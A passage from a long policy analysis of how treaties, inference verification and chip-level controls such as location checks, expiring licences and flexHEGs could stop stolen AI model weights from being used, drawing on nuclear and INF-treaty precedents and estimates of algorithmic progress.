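The MIRI draft acknowledges that its approach depends on acting early. It says that if somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, or one that can automate much of AI research, governments must control inference as well as training, and those controls would be more invasive. Its measures against states outside the treaty begin with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and its possible conditions for eventually lifting the halt include strong controls on proliferation. These priorities make sense only if the most capable existing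 model is fairly harmless.

The draft would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. This limit is strict by the standards of compute governance, and it would prevent the research programme and the cyber unit from operating at any single unmonitored site. But the weapons team needs only 16 H100s to run a model with a trillion weights. It could buy them for about $500,000 and use them without exceeding the limit.

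The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the second plan, Plan A, as a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, unlike the project's earlier forecast of very rapid AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would send new and existing chips to data centres that both can audit.

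Plan A comes closer to a true model inventory, because chips under its inference controls would run only approved weights with approved software. Inspectors could wipe a rack's memory and reload it from a collection of approved models, which would remove a stolen model and anything else that didn't belong. The weights of advanced models would also have to be kept in fewer places, which guards could protect better. But a spy who got into the collection might find every approved model there.

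### Cost, secrecy and readiness

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets, since nobody has built the system at scale. Checking only a sample of requests keeps the extra computation small. In his example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, so a million checks a day would cover one request in 17,000. Even if re-running a request took a hundred times as much computation as answering it, the checks would use about 0.6% of the fleet's capacity. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that Plan A's regulations would raise chip prices by a few percent, and notes that the price of computing falls much faster than that each year. Governments that fear superintelligence could probably bear the expense, though the cost of the guards and shielded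 rooms is harder to estimate than the cost of the computing.

Operators have more reason to worry about secrets. The sealed facility processes weights, customers' data and training methods on machines that a rival controls. Cankaya thinks there is practically no tolerance for leaks to that rival, and even a deliberate fault could transmit one bit of information. He proposes letting both sides watch everything that leaves, limiting the output to a bare verdict and investigating if faults become too frequent. Leaking an entire model this way would take far too long, but a valuable training method might fit on a few pages.

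An article in Lawfare proposes a more elegant answer. Cryptographers have developed ways for one party to run an agreed program on private data and prove that the result is correct without revealing the data. With such proofs, the rival's machines could be kept out of the facility. But the proofs are slow to produce. One system took 803 seconds on a single graphics chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips could still produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed in a day, that would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. A cyber unit's 50 chips would be 0.025% of that fleet, so the proofs would very probably expose it within two days. For a model a hundred times larger, the operator would have to set aside 1,000 chips to get the same result.

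The taps might also make theft harder. An owner that keeps a complete record of the data leaving its pods can search that record for a copy of the weights. One of the studies Cankaya cites uses re-runs to limit how much of a model an intruder could smuggle out inside the model's answers. Neither method would stop someone from copying the weights from somewhere else, such as a researcher's machine.

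The technology is immature, though some of its parts aren't new. Stock exchanges already record their network traffic with taps, and according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, two groups have prototyped taps for AI clusters. Cankaya wants a system that operators could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, but he lists many unsolved problems, including how to install the taps securely and how to protect the screening programs from manipulation. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says the current prototypes for verifying inference are probably ineffective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as models learn and improve in new ways. This is a more serious problem for compartmentalization than for an inventory, because a re-run can show that the declared weights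 didn't produce an answer, whatever else the chips were doing.

The checks also need to cover nearly every chip. Plan A estimates that the unmonitored share of the world's computing power might be as low as 0.1%, at the optimistic end of its range. It is reasonable to argue that so small a share would greatly slow a secret training programme compared with one that had all the world's chips. But if the world has 20.2 million frontier chips, 0.1% of them is about 20,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could run the 30,000 research agents 13 times over, or supply more than 1,200 weapons teams. They could also be spread out. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small deployments in different countries could together rival a large one without any of them being big enough to detect.

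## Controls built into AI chips

Network taps and sealed facilities can only monitor chips that inspectors know about. A control inside a chip would move with it, even to a site nobody had found. Researchers call such a control a hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a function built into or attached to a chip that reports or limits where and how people use the chip.

Controls built into AI chips have four main designs. Location checks and renewable licences apply regardless of what the chip is computing. Limits on which chips may connect to each other mainly hinder training. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees use a secure processor beside the chip to enforce rules that could cover training, inference or both.

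### Locating a chip by its delay

An advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has. To check the chip's location, a landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends it a message. The chip uses its key to prove its identity in the reply, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the exchange takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100t kilometres away.

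Suppose a company says that its chips are in Singapore, and a landmark there receives a reply from one of them within two milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 kilometres of the landmark. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that using several landmarks would locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

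*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several ways to defeat the location check. An owner can slow the chip's reply to make it seem farther away, or use unusually fast connections to make it seem nearer if the estimate assumes ordinary internet delays. An intruder who takes over a landmark can falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a registry of where each chip belongs and many landmarks near countries with a high risk of smuggling. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a protocol that still works if some of the landmarks are compromised. But no protocol can locate a chip in a crate or warehouse, because the chip can't reply until someone installs it and connects it to a network.

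A location check can show that somebody has moved a chip, but not what the chip is computing, so a state could pass every check while running a stolen model on chips in their authorised location.

### Licences that expire

A renewable licence would let an authority stop a chip from working. The issuer sends the chip a signed message that authorises it to run until a certain date. The chip's firmware checks the signature and the date, and shuts down the main functions if the licence has expired. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to remotely deactivating a stolen iPhone. Before renewing a licence, the issuer could require a location check and proof that nobody has tampered with the chip.

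With a 30-day licence, a smuggled chip would stop working within a month unless the smugglers defeated the mechanism. A small team might get some useful work out of a stolen model in that time, but it would need a steady supply of newly smuggled chips to continue.

A licence is less effective against a thief who holds the chips lawfully. The issuer would have no reason to refuse renewal until it learned of the theft, and would then have to work out which chips were running the model. If that failed, it could refuse to renew every chip licence in the country, but this would also shut down the chips used by hospitals and ordinary businesses.

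### Limits on connections and modes

Under the third design, each chip would exchange data only with chips on an approved list, and the owner would need permission to add more. Scher and Thiergart's inspectors would achieve a similar effect by slowing the links between pods. Both measures would hinder frontier training but not a thief running separate copies of a stolen model on 16 chips each. A list short enough to stop the thief would also prevent lawful users from running large models.

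*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes giving chips separate modes for training and inference. In inference mode, some functions needed for training would stay locked until an authority unlocked them. The paper doesn't specify which functions, and choosing them would be difficult because training and inference both consist largely of the same matrix multiplications.

Even if the modes worked perfectly, a thief could run the stolen model in inference mode. The restriction would prevent the thief from fine-tuning the model on those chips, which could be a nuisance if the owner had trained it to refuse requests about weapons and the thief wanted to remove those refusals. But fine-tuning takes so little compute that the thief could do it on a few unrestricted chips and load the altered weights onto the restricted ones. The modes would be more of an obstacle to an intelligence recursion, which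 needs many training experiments.

### Rules that a secure processor enforces

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, introduced in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research funder ARIA. Each AI chip would have a much simpler chip beside it, called a guarantee processor, which would collect data on what the AI chip was doing and check it against a set of rules. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware from physical tampering. Because the checks would run locally, the owner wouldn't have to send private data to an outside authority.

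According to Scher and Thiergart, a strong flexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could trust the chip to follow the rules wherever it was. Whether it would stop a thief depends on those rules, and a limit on training compute alone would not be enough.

A rule against unapproved models could stop the thief, but the guarantee processor would have to recognise the weights the chip loads. An authority could keep a register of approved models and sign a list of their hashes. A large model is spread over several chips, so the list would need a separate hash for each small block of weights. The guarantee processor would hash each block as it arrived and stop the computation if the hash was not on the list.

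The list would have to name approved models, because a thief could evade a list of known stolen ones by making a tiny change to every block. The altered copy would match nothing on a list of approved models, so the chip would refuse to run it.

Hashing the weights wouldn't be enough, because a chip handles weights, prompts and intermediate results all as numbers, and a program could load a stolen model's weights as if they were ordinary data. The guarantee processor would also have to check the program and allow only approved software that kept weights separate from other data. This is close to the inference controls in Plan A, but a flexHEG would enforce them without an inspector in the building.

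These restrictions would burden honest users. A hospital that fine-tuned an open-weight model would have to register the result before using it. Training produces new weights at every step, none of which could be on the list, so developers would need chips with a separate permission to train. As with a treaty's model inventory, the authority would also need evidence of where each model came from.

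### The chips a thief could use

These designs don't help if the thief can use chips that lack them. Public figures for China give a rough idea of how many such chips a rival has, though the number is hard to estimate. Epoch AI counts about 1.12 million frontier chips there. The count doesn't separate lawful imports, smuggled chips and domestically made chips, so their shares have to come from other evidence.

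China has lawfully bought almost no chips with a compulsory control mechanism, because no American law yet requires one. Recent sales have also been very small. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that none had shipped by then. Nvidia has since halted shipments to China of the H200, the main chip involved.

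Estimates of smuggling vary widely. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. At about $31,000 per H100, $800 million would buy about 26,000 chips, or about 2% of the stock. The true figure may be much higher. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. If smuggled chips were worth $5 billion in total, they would make up about 14% of the stock, or somewhat less if that price included servers.

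Older imports and Chinese-made chips probably account for most of the rest. Huawei makes its own AI chips, and if it made all those at Horinger, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, its chips at that site alone would be about 7% of China's stock. China also has the million or more graphics cards, just below the export limits, that its companies bought in 2026. A mechanism that applied only to restricted chips wouldn't cover those either.

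| Chips in China | Rough share | What could stop a stolen model |
|---|---|---|
| Bought lawfully, with a compulsory mechanism | About none | A refused licence or a rule on approved models |
| Smuggled | 2% to 15% | The same, but only on future chips that have the mechanism |
| Older or exempt imports | Probably large | Nothing, without an update that the owner accepts |
| Made in China | At least several percent | Nothing, unless China adopts its own controls |

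Manufacturers could add some functions to older chips through firmware updates. But the owner would have to install the update, and a state that wanted to run a stolen model would refuse. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is secure enough, so a reliable mechanism may require new chips.

Even the smallest of these groups of chips would be enough for a thief. At the low estimate, the 26,000 smuggled chips could run the 30,000 research agents 17 times over. If the 880,000 approved chips had arrived with a working mechanism, it would have covered about 44% of the enlarged stock, and the thief could still have used the rest.

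Hendrycks and colleagues expect the gaps to close gradually as owners replace old chips with more secure ones. A rival that depended on imports would then eventually be at a disadvantage, because its uncontrolled chips would wear out and need far more power than new ones for the same work. That could be expensive for anyone running a national service or a million research agents, but a weapons team could keep 16 old chips going for years with a few spares.

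The proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* are mainly meant to deny chips to terrorists and small pariah states, which can't make their own. Licences and rules on approved models would be more useful against them than against China, particularly if a group could only buy recent chips from smugglers. But an H100 without these controls can still run a stolen model after its first owner sells it, so the controls would work poorly until such second-hand chips became scarce or too old to be useful.

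### What exists in December 2026

Location checks are the furthest along. Avellar and Grunewald think the checks could be working within about a year. They report that someone has built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, but give no measurements of its accuracy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who said in 2025 that Google's parent, Alphabet, was using something similar to track its own AI chips.

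Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* describes it as a small program that runs on customers' servers and sends information about the chips to a cloud service managed by Nvidia. The tool has no remote off-switch. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), the service became generally available in May, free of charge.

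On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use the tool. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if these are all frontier chips, they make up only about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing to comply.

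The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips exported from the United States. The checks would have to use "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time the bill becomes law. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), inspections or sworn statements from companies would also be acceptable. Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. The bill doesn't require a way to disable the chips.

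The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The proposal gained support in November after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had not endorsed it. Congress was still considering it on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The head of an advocacy group told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass.

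The other mechanisms are further from use than location checks. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. FlexHEGs were still at the design stage when Petrie and colleagues described them in 2025.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that whoever owns a chip can take it apart. A state has laboratories and plenty of time, and could try to extract the secret key or bypass the processor that checks the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest seals and motion sensors that would disable a chip if somebody tampered with it. They say these measures are meant to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not to be perfectly secure.

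That is a reasonable aim for controlling large training runs. If defeating the protection took $50,000 of skilled work per chip, unlocking 100,000 chips would cost $5 billion. Unlocking a weapons team's 16 chips would cost $800,000, which a state could easily afford. A single firmware flaw could be worse, because exploiting it might unlock every chip of the same type.

Foreign buyers also have to trust whoever issues the licences. An American authority with control over renewals could shut down another country's data centres during a dispute by refusing to renew their licences. A hacker who gained control of the licensing system could do the same. Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia about tracking features and possible backdoors. To address part of this problem, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes making the guarantee processor simple enough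 for outsiders to examine and publishing its design. Buyers could then check the rules without trusting the manufacturer's word, but they would still have to confirm that the chips they received matched the published design.

Manufacturers worry about losing sales. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its requirements unproven and potentially unworkable. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements, but they never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. The direct cost seems modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Losing customers could cost manufacturers far more, especially if buyers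 feared that a location check would later become an off-switch.

China could refuse to buy controlled chips. Supporters of the controls can reply that China would then have to depend on smuggling and its own industry, and so would have less computing power. But none of its chips would be under foreign control.

China might still put similar controls in its own chips. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the United States and China share an interest in keeping AI chips from terrorists, much as the United States wants Russia to keep track of Russian nuclear material. China could therefore accept a rule that stopped criminals from running a stolen model, while keeping enough unrestricted chips for its own intelligence services to run one.

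## Arms control that missed weapons acquired by transfer

For decades, arms control inspectors have checked reactors, enrichment plants and missile factories, much as the schemes for AI would have them check large data centres. But some states got their weapons, or the means of making them, from others. In the early 1980s, China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough uranium for two bombs. Between 1997 and 2003, Libya bought centrifuges and bomb drawings from a smuggling network. In 1990, Soviet missiles of a type that a treaty had supposedly abolished turned up in the armies of three Soviet allies.

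The first two cases concern the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material.

### China and Pakistan

Most public knowledge of the Chinese transfer comes from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. Smith and Warrick's *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes* draws on accounts that Khan wrote and that a former journalist passed to the Washington Post. According to Khan, a Pakistani military transport plane left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 carrying weapons-grade uranium in five stainless-steel boxes and the blueprint for a simple bomb that China had already tested. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) traces the deal to a 1976 meeting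 between Mao Zedong and Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, and puts the uranium at 50 kilograms, close to two of the IAEA's significant quantities. In return, Pakistan gave China enrichment technology.

IAEA inspectors had no chance of finding the uranium. China did not join the NPT until 1992, and Pakistan never has. The inspectors visited only certain Pakistani sites, such as the Canadian-built reactor at Karachi, and nobody inspected China's military stocks. The case is therefore little evidence of how well inspections work, because none took place at the sites involved.

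Officials told Smith and Warrick that American intelligence had known about the transfer for decades, and that they had once confronted the Chinese in private but had never raised it in public or tried to punish China for it. Khan's account of the uranium appeared in November 2009, some 27 years after the flight, and reporters had already disclosed the transfer of design data by then. For most of that time, the public did not know because the American government had decided not to disclose it.

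China denies having helped any country to get nuclear weapons. Khan was under house arrest after a scandal over his own sales of nuclear technology, and he had an obvious interest in showing that governments had approved his dealings. But current and former American officials say his account confirms what their intelligence agencies had long concluded. Some details remain uncertain. The blog post *Chinese aid to Pakistan’s nuclear weapons program* (2017) dates the delivery to 1981. It also cites Khan as saying that Pakistan stored the loaned uranium until 1985 and then offered to return it, and that China told Pakistan to keep it as a gift.

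Such a gift seems extremely rare. In Ploughshares' *China supplied weapon-grade uranium to Pakistan, Khan asserts*, Hans Kristensen, a specialist on nuclear arsenals, says he knows of no other case in which a nuclear power gave a non-nuclear country highly enriched uranium for military use.

### Libya and the Khan network

Libya belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had been visiting its declared facilities, chiefly a Soviet-supplied research reactor near Tripoli, since the early 1980s. From 1997, Libya secretly bought equipment, mainly centrifuges, from a network that Khan ran alongside his official work. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope used in bombs. Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for about 200 more, and ordered 10,000 of a better model. According to the Arms Control Association, the network also delivered the gas itself, uranium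 hexafluoride, in September 2000 and February 2001. Libya later confirmed that it had also obtained Chinese bomb design information from the network.

The inspectors missed all this because Libya kept it away from the sites it had declared. British and American intelligence found it by investigating the sellers. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who worked for the network, has said he tipped off the CIA about a shipment. In October 2003, the German owner of the freighter BBC China diverted the ship to an Italian port at the request of the American and German governments. Officials there removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

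Libya announced in December that it would give up its weapons programmes, about six years after its first centrifuges arrived. How much the seizure influenced the decision is disputed, because Libya had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March. On 10 March 2004, the IAEA's governing board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement. In its resolution, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), the board applauded Libya's decision to disclose and abandon the programmes and referred the matter to the Security Council for information only.

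After Libya's disclosure, the IAEA was still trying in 2004 to establish where the uranium hexafluoride had come from. A Malaysian police report named Pakistan, while the agency had uncorroborated information pointing to North Korea. Dawn's *Probe into Libya's N-plan not over* (2004) reports that the agency also needed to verify that Libya had not passed the bomb drawings to anyone else. It could ask people and compare records, but copying leaves no trace on the drawings themselves.

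### The SS-23 missiles

The third case arose under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, one of the most closely inspected arms treaties ever signed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how the two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. In the summer of 1988, American inspectors checked the listed Soviet sites, including bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Up to 30 inspectors then kept a permanent watch outside a Soviet missile factory. By the end of May 1991, the Americans had carried out more than 400 inspections and the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, including all 239 of the SS-23s it had declared.

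On 23 February 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the Bush administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had eliminated all 957 of its shorter-range missiles, a treaty category covering the SS-23 and one other type. Within days, an East German newspaper revealed that East Germany had as many as 24 SS-23s. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria then admitted having some too. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) gives the total as 72, with 24 in each country, and says the Soviet Union had transferred them two years before it signed the treaty. The Soviet declaration therefore omitted nearly a quarter of the 311 SS-23s now known.

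The inspectors had counted correctly, but the treaty bound only the two superpowers. Americans could enter the Soviet missile bases in East Germany but not the East German army's. The Soviet Union had wanted a wider treaty requiring West Germany to scrap its American-made Pershing missiles, but the United States insisted on a bilateral one. West Germany eventually promised to destroy its missiles anyway. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, adds that American negotiators never asked about missiles the Soviet Union shared with its allies, partly because they didn't want to discuss the Pershings.

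American intelligence had not noticed the missiles either. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, complained that the agencies had too little information even to suspect that they existed. Representative Henry Hyde was the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee and a sceptic about arms control, but a 1993 presidential report also dates the American discovery to early 1990. In 1988 the Pentagon had estimated only that the Soviet Union had "over 75" SS-23s, which was too imprecise to check a declaration of 239. The discovery came about five years after the transfer and a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, and Hyde credited it to the political transformation of Eastern Europe.

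### Whether the SS-23 transfers broke the treaty

The Soviet Union denied any violation, arguing that it had transferred the missiles before signing and that the three recipients weren't parties to the treaty. The treaty's wording gives this some support, since it requires each side to eliminate "its" missiles. According to the 1993 report, which Hafemeister quotes, several articles taken together also prohibit transfers after signature. A party had to destroy all its missiles and could not produce more, so it could not lawfully have any left to give away. Whether the transfer was a violation therefore depends partly on its date, which Hyde doubted anyone could establish from old intelligence.

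The American government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith by concealing what amounted to a programme of cooperation with its allies. It also found that the Soviet Union had "probably violated" a narrower rule by failing to destroy the re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads, that such programmes had released. The report did not list the transfer itself among the definite violations.

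The motive is also in some doubt. Some American officials told the Los Angeles Times in March 1990 that they thought the missiles had got "lost", while Hyde suspected deliberate concealment. The East German missiles were destroyed by November 1991, but the last Bulgarian ones survived until October 2002. In the State Department paper *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Ford (2020) counts the transfers among the treaty's early problems that the parties eventually resolved.

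### What governments changed

The most important reform was a response to Iraq, which had hidden its own production. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large covert nuclear weapons programme that annual IAEA inspections had almost entirely missed (Congressional Research Service, 2017). *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* notes that some of the work had taken place in buildings next to the ones the IAEA was inspecting. The IAEA acknowledged that its system had focused mainly on what states declared.

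In May 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which states can voluntarily add to their safeguards agreements. A state that adopts it must tell the IAEA about much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Among other things, it must report the scale of listed activities, most of them the manufacture of sensitive equipment, and its exports of listed equipment and materials (Mayhew, 2023). Inspectors may also visit undeclared locations to investigate suspicious activity. By October 2017, the protocol was in force in 129 countries.

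Export reports can expose a secret purchase. If one government reports selling centrifuge parts to a country that has declared no enrichment plant, the IAEA has reason to ask why. But this works only if the exporting government knows about the sale and is willing to report it. Khan's network used private workshops and middlemen in several countries, whose governments often didn't know what the goods were for. China was unlikely to report a secret gift to Pakistan. The protocol's lists also date from the 1990s, while the main group of supplier countries has revised its own list more than a dozen times. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, has suggested that governments also report exports they refuse, since a refused order can reveal what a state is trying to buy.

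In May 2003, the United States and ten other countries also launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members cooperate to stop and search ships and aircraft suspected of carrying weapons materials. The interception of the BBC China shows that this can work if someone knows which ship to stop.

Missile transfers were the easiest to ban on paper. The START treaty of 1991 barred both superpowers from transferring the strategic weapons it covered to other countries. It exempted existing patterns of cooperation, which allowed the United States to keep supplying Trident missiles to Britain. Such a clause clarifies what is legal, but someone still has to detect the transfer.

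These reforms would partly help against the theft of model weights. Export reports and interdiction could reveal or stop shipments of the chips that a poorly equipped thief needs. They would do little about the weights themselves, which have no lawful exporter to report them and can cross a border over a network. The nearest equivalent to an export report would be requiring the victim to report the theft. California's SB 53 requires this only if somebody has been hurt.

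### What carries over to stolen weights

A recipient's options depend on what it received.

| What changes hands | Does the supplier lose it? | Can the recipient copy it? | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | Yes | No | A bomb design and other components |
| Centrifuges | Yes | Only by manufacturing more | Uranium, a plant and operators |
| Bomb drawings | No | Yes | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
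| SS-23 missiles | Yes | No | Launchers, crews and warheads |
| Model weights | No | Yes | Chips |

Inspectors accounting for China's uranium might have noticed that 50 kilograms were missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Weights spread more like the bomb design, which went from China to Pakistan and then, through Khan's network, to Libya. American officials worry that Khan shared related information with Iran too. But Libya couldn't use the design without enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. The chips needed to use a stolen model are ordinary commercial goods, so in this respect theft of weights is harder to contain than any of the three transfers.

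Libya's purchases are a more encouraging precedent. After about six years, Libya had completed one test group of nine centrifuges and, by its own account, had never put uranium gas into them. It still had to import thousands of machines, build a plant and learn to run it, and each step gave intelligence agencies another chance to notice. A thief who has to assemble chips for a large research programme would create similar chances. A state that already owns the chips is closer to Pakistan's position when the uranium arrived, because somebody else has already done the slow and visible part of the work.

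The willingness of the supplier also matters. China and the Soviet Union gave willingly, so supplier and recipient both had reason to keep the secret. An AI company that discovers a theft has good reason to tell its government, so a discovered theft is easier to expose than a gift. But a willing supplier can be pressed to stop, while the equivalent remedy for theft is better security. The closest AI parallel to Pakistan's case would be a government deliberately giving a frontier model to an ally. The company's security team would have no intrusion to find, and a treaty aimed only at theft would not cover the gift.

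Arms control has also been able to tolerate small leaks. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the Senate that verification was effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time to respond. The 72 SS-23s equaled about 4% of the missiles the Soviet Union destroyed, and the 1993 report still concluded that the treaty had strengthened Western security. But inspectors who judged a theft of weights by its share of the total would badly underestimate it, because thieves can make many copies from one.

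### How the transfers were found

The three cases only partly support the claim that intelligence and defectors find the transfers that inspectors miss. Intelligence agencies discovered the Chinese uranium and the Libyan centrifuges, but they missed the SS-23s until East Germany's politics changed. No defector is known to have exposed any of the three, although two insiders, Khan and Tinner, supplied important information. The best-known defector in this field, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, fled Iraq in 1995. His departure led Iraq to hand over a large number of documents, but they mainly concerned weapons that Iraq was trying to produce itself.

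Three cases are also too few to show how often such transfers happen or how often intelligence agencies find them. All three eventually came to light, but others may remain secret, and nobody can count the transfers that governments abandoned for fear of being caught.

Libya and the SS-23s support the narrower lesson well. In both cases, inspectors had regular access to declared sites and still did not know what the state, or its allies, had acquired. The Bush administration's statement to Congress in February 1990 was accurate about the missiles the Soviet Union had declared, but it was not evidence about the others. An AI treaty's inspectors could likewise report truthfully that a country had conducted no forbidden training run while its intelligence service was using a stolen model.

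Inspectors became much more useful in Libya once they knew what to look for. By August 2004, the IAEA had found Libya's account of its enrichment programme consistent with the information available to the agency. If a company reported the theft of its weights, chip registers and records of the chips' work could likewise show inspectors which sites to visit and which claims to check.

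## Stolen methods and training below the thresholds

A thief who steals a training method rather than a finished model still has to train one, but the training run may be smaller than the threshold set by a law or treaty.

### How far a better method shrinks a run

Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 took, and the threshold is 10²⁶. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given level of capability by r each year, someone whose methods are t years newer than the developer's can train an equal model with

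C = 5 × 10²⁶ / rᵗ.

The compute needed for the run falls to the threshold when t = ln 5 / ln r. The table gives this time at four rates of improvement for this threshold, the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and the threshold of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Improvement per year | To reach 10²⁶ | To reach 10²⁵ | To reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
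| 6 times | 0.9 years | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 7 months | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | 5 months | 11 months | 1.5 years |

Stolen methods reduce the compute a thief needs to match the model only if they are newer than the methods that produced it. With the original methods, the thief's run would also take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many methods also become public without any theft, so the thief gains only the owner's lead over public methods. Suppose the model was trained with methods that are now public, and the owner's secret methods are six months ahead. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, the theft reduces the run to about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still well over the threshold. If the yearly factor is 60, the theft reduces the run to 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

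The lowest rate comes from Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the 1.5 years in the table could range from just under one year to 2.7 years. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what the models can do.

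Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put scores from many tests on one scale and estimated about 6× a year. That estimate is very uncertain because it covers fewer years and depends on training compute figures that developers often don't disclose. The range of 16 to 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, a tentative analysis that Aaron Scher, of Scher and Thiergart, posted in December 2025. He looked at how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones. Some later models may have learned from stronger models' answers or from better data, and a thief with only a description of the training method would have neither.

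The gains may also be smaller at the thief's scale. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to explain the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho's team had estimated between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement. They traced most of the rest to changes whose advantage grows with the size of the run, especially the switch to the Transformer. This probably matters little to a thief who trains at a fifth of the owner's scale, but it could matter a great deal to one who trains at a five-hundredth.

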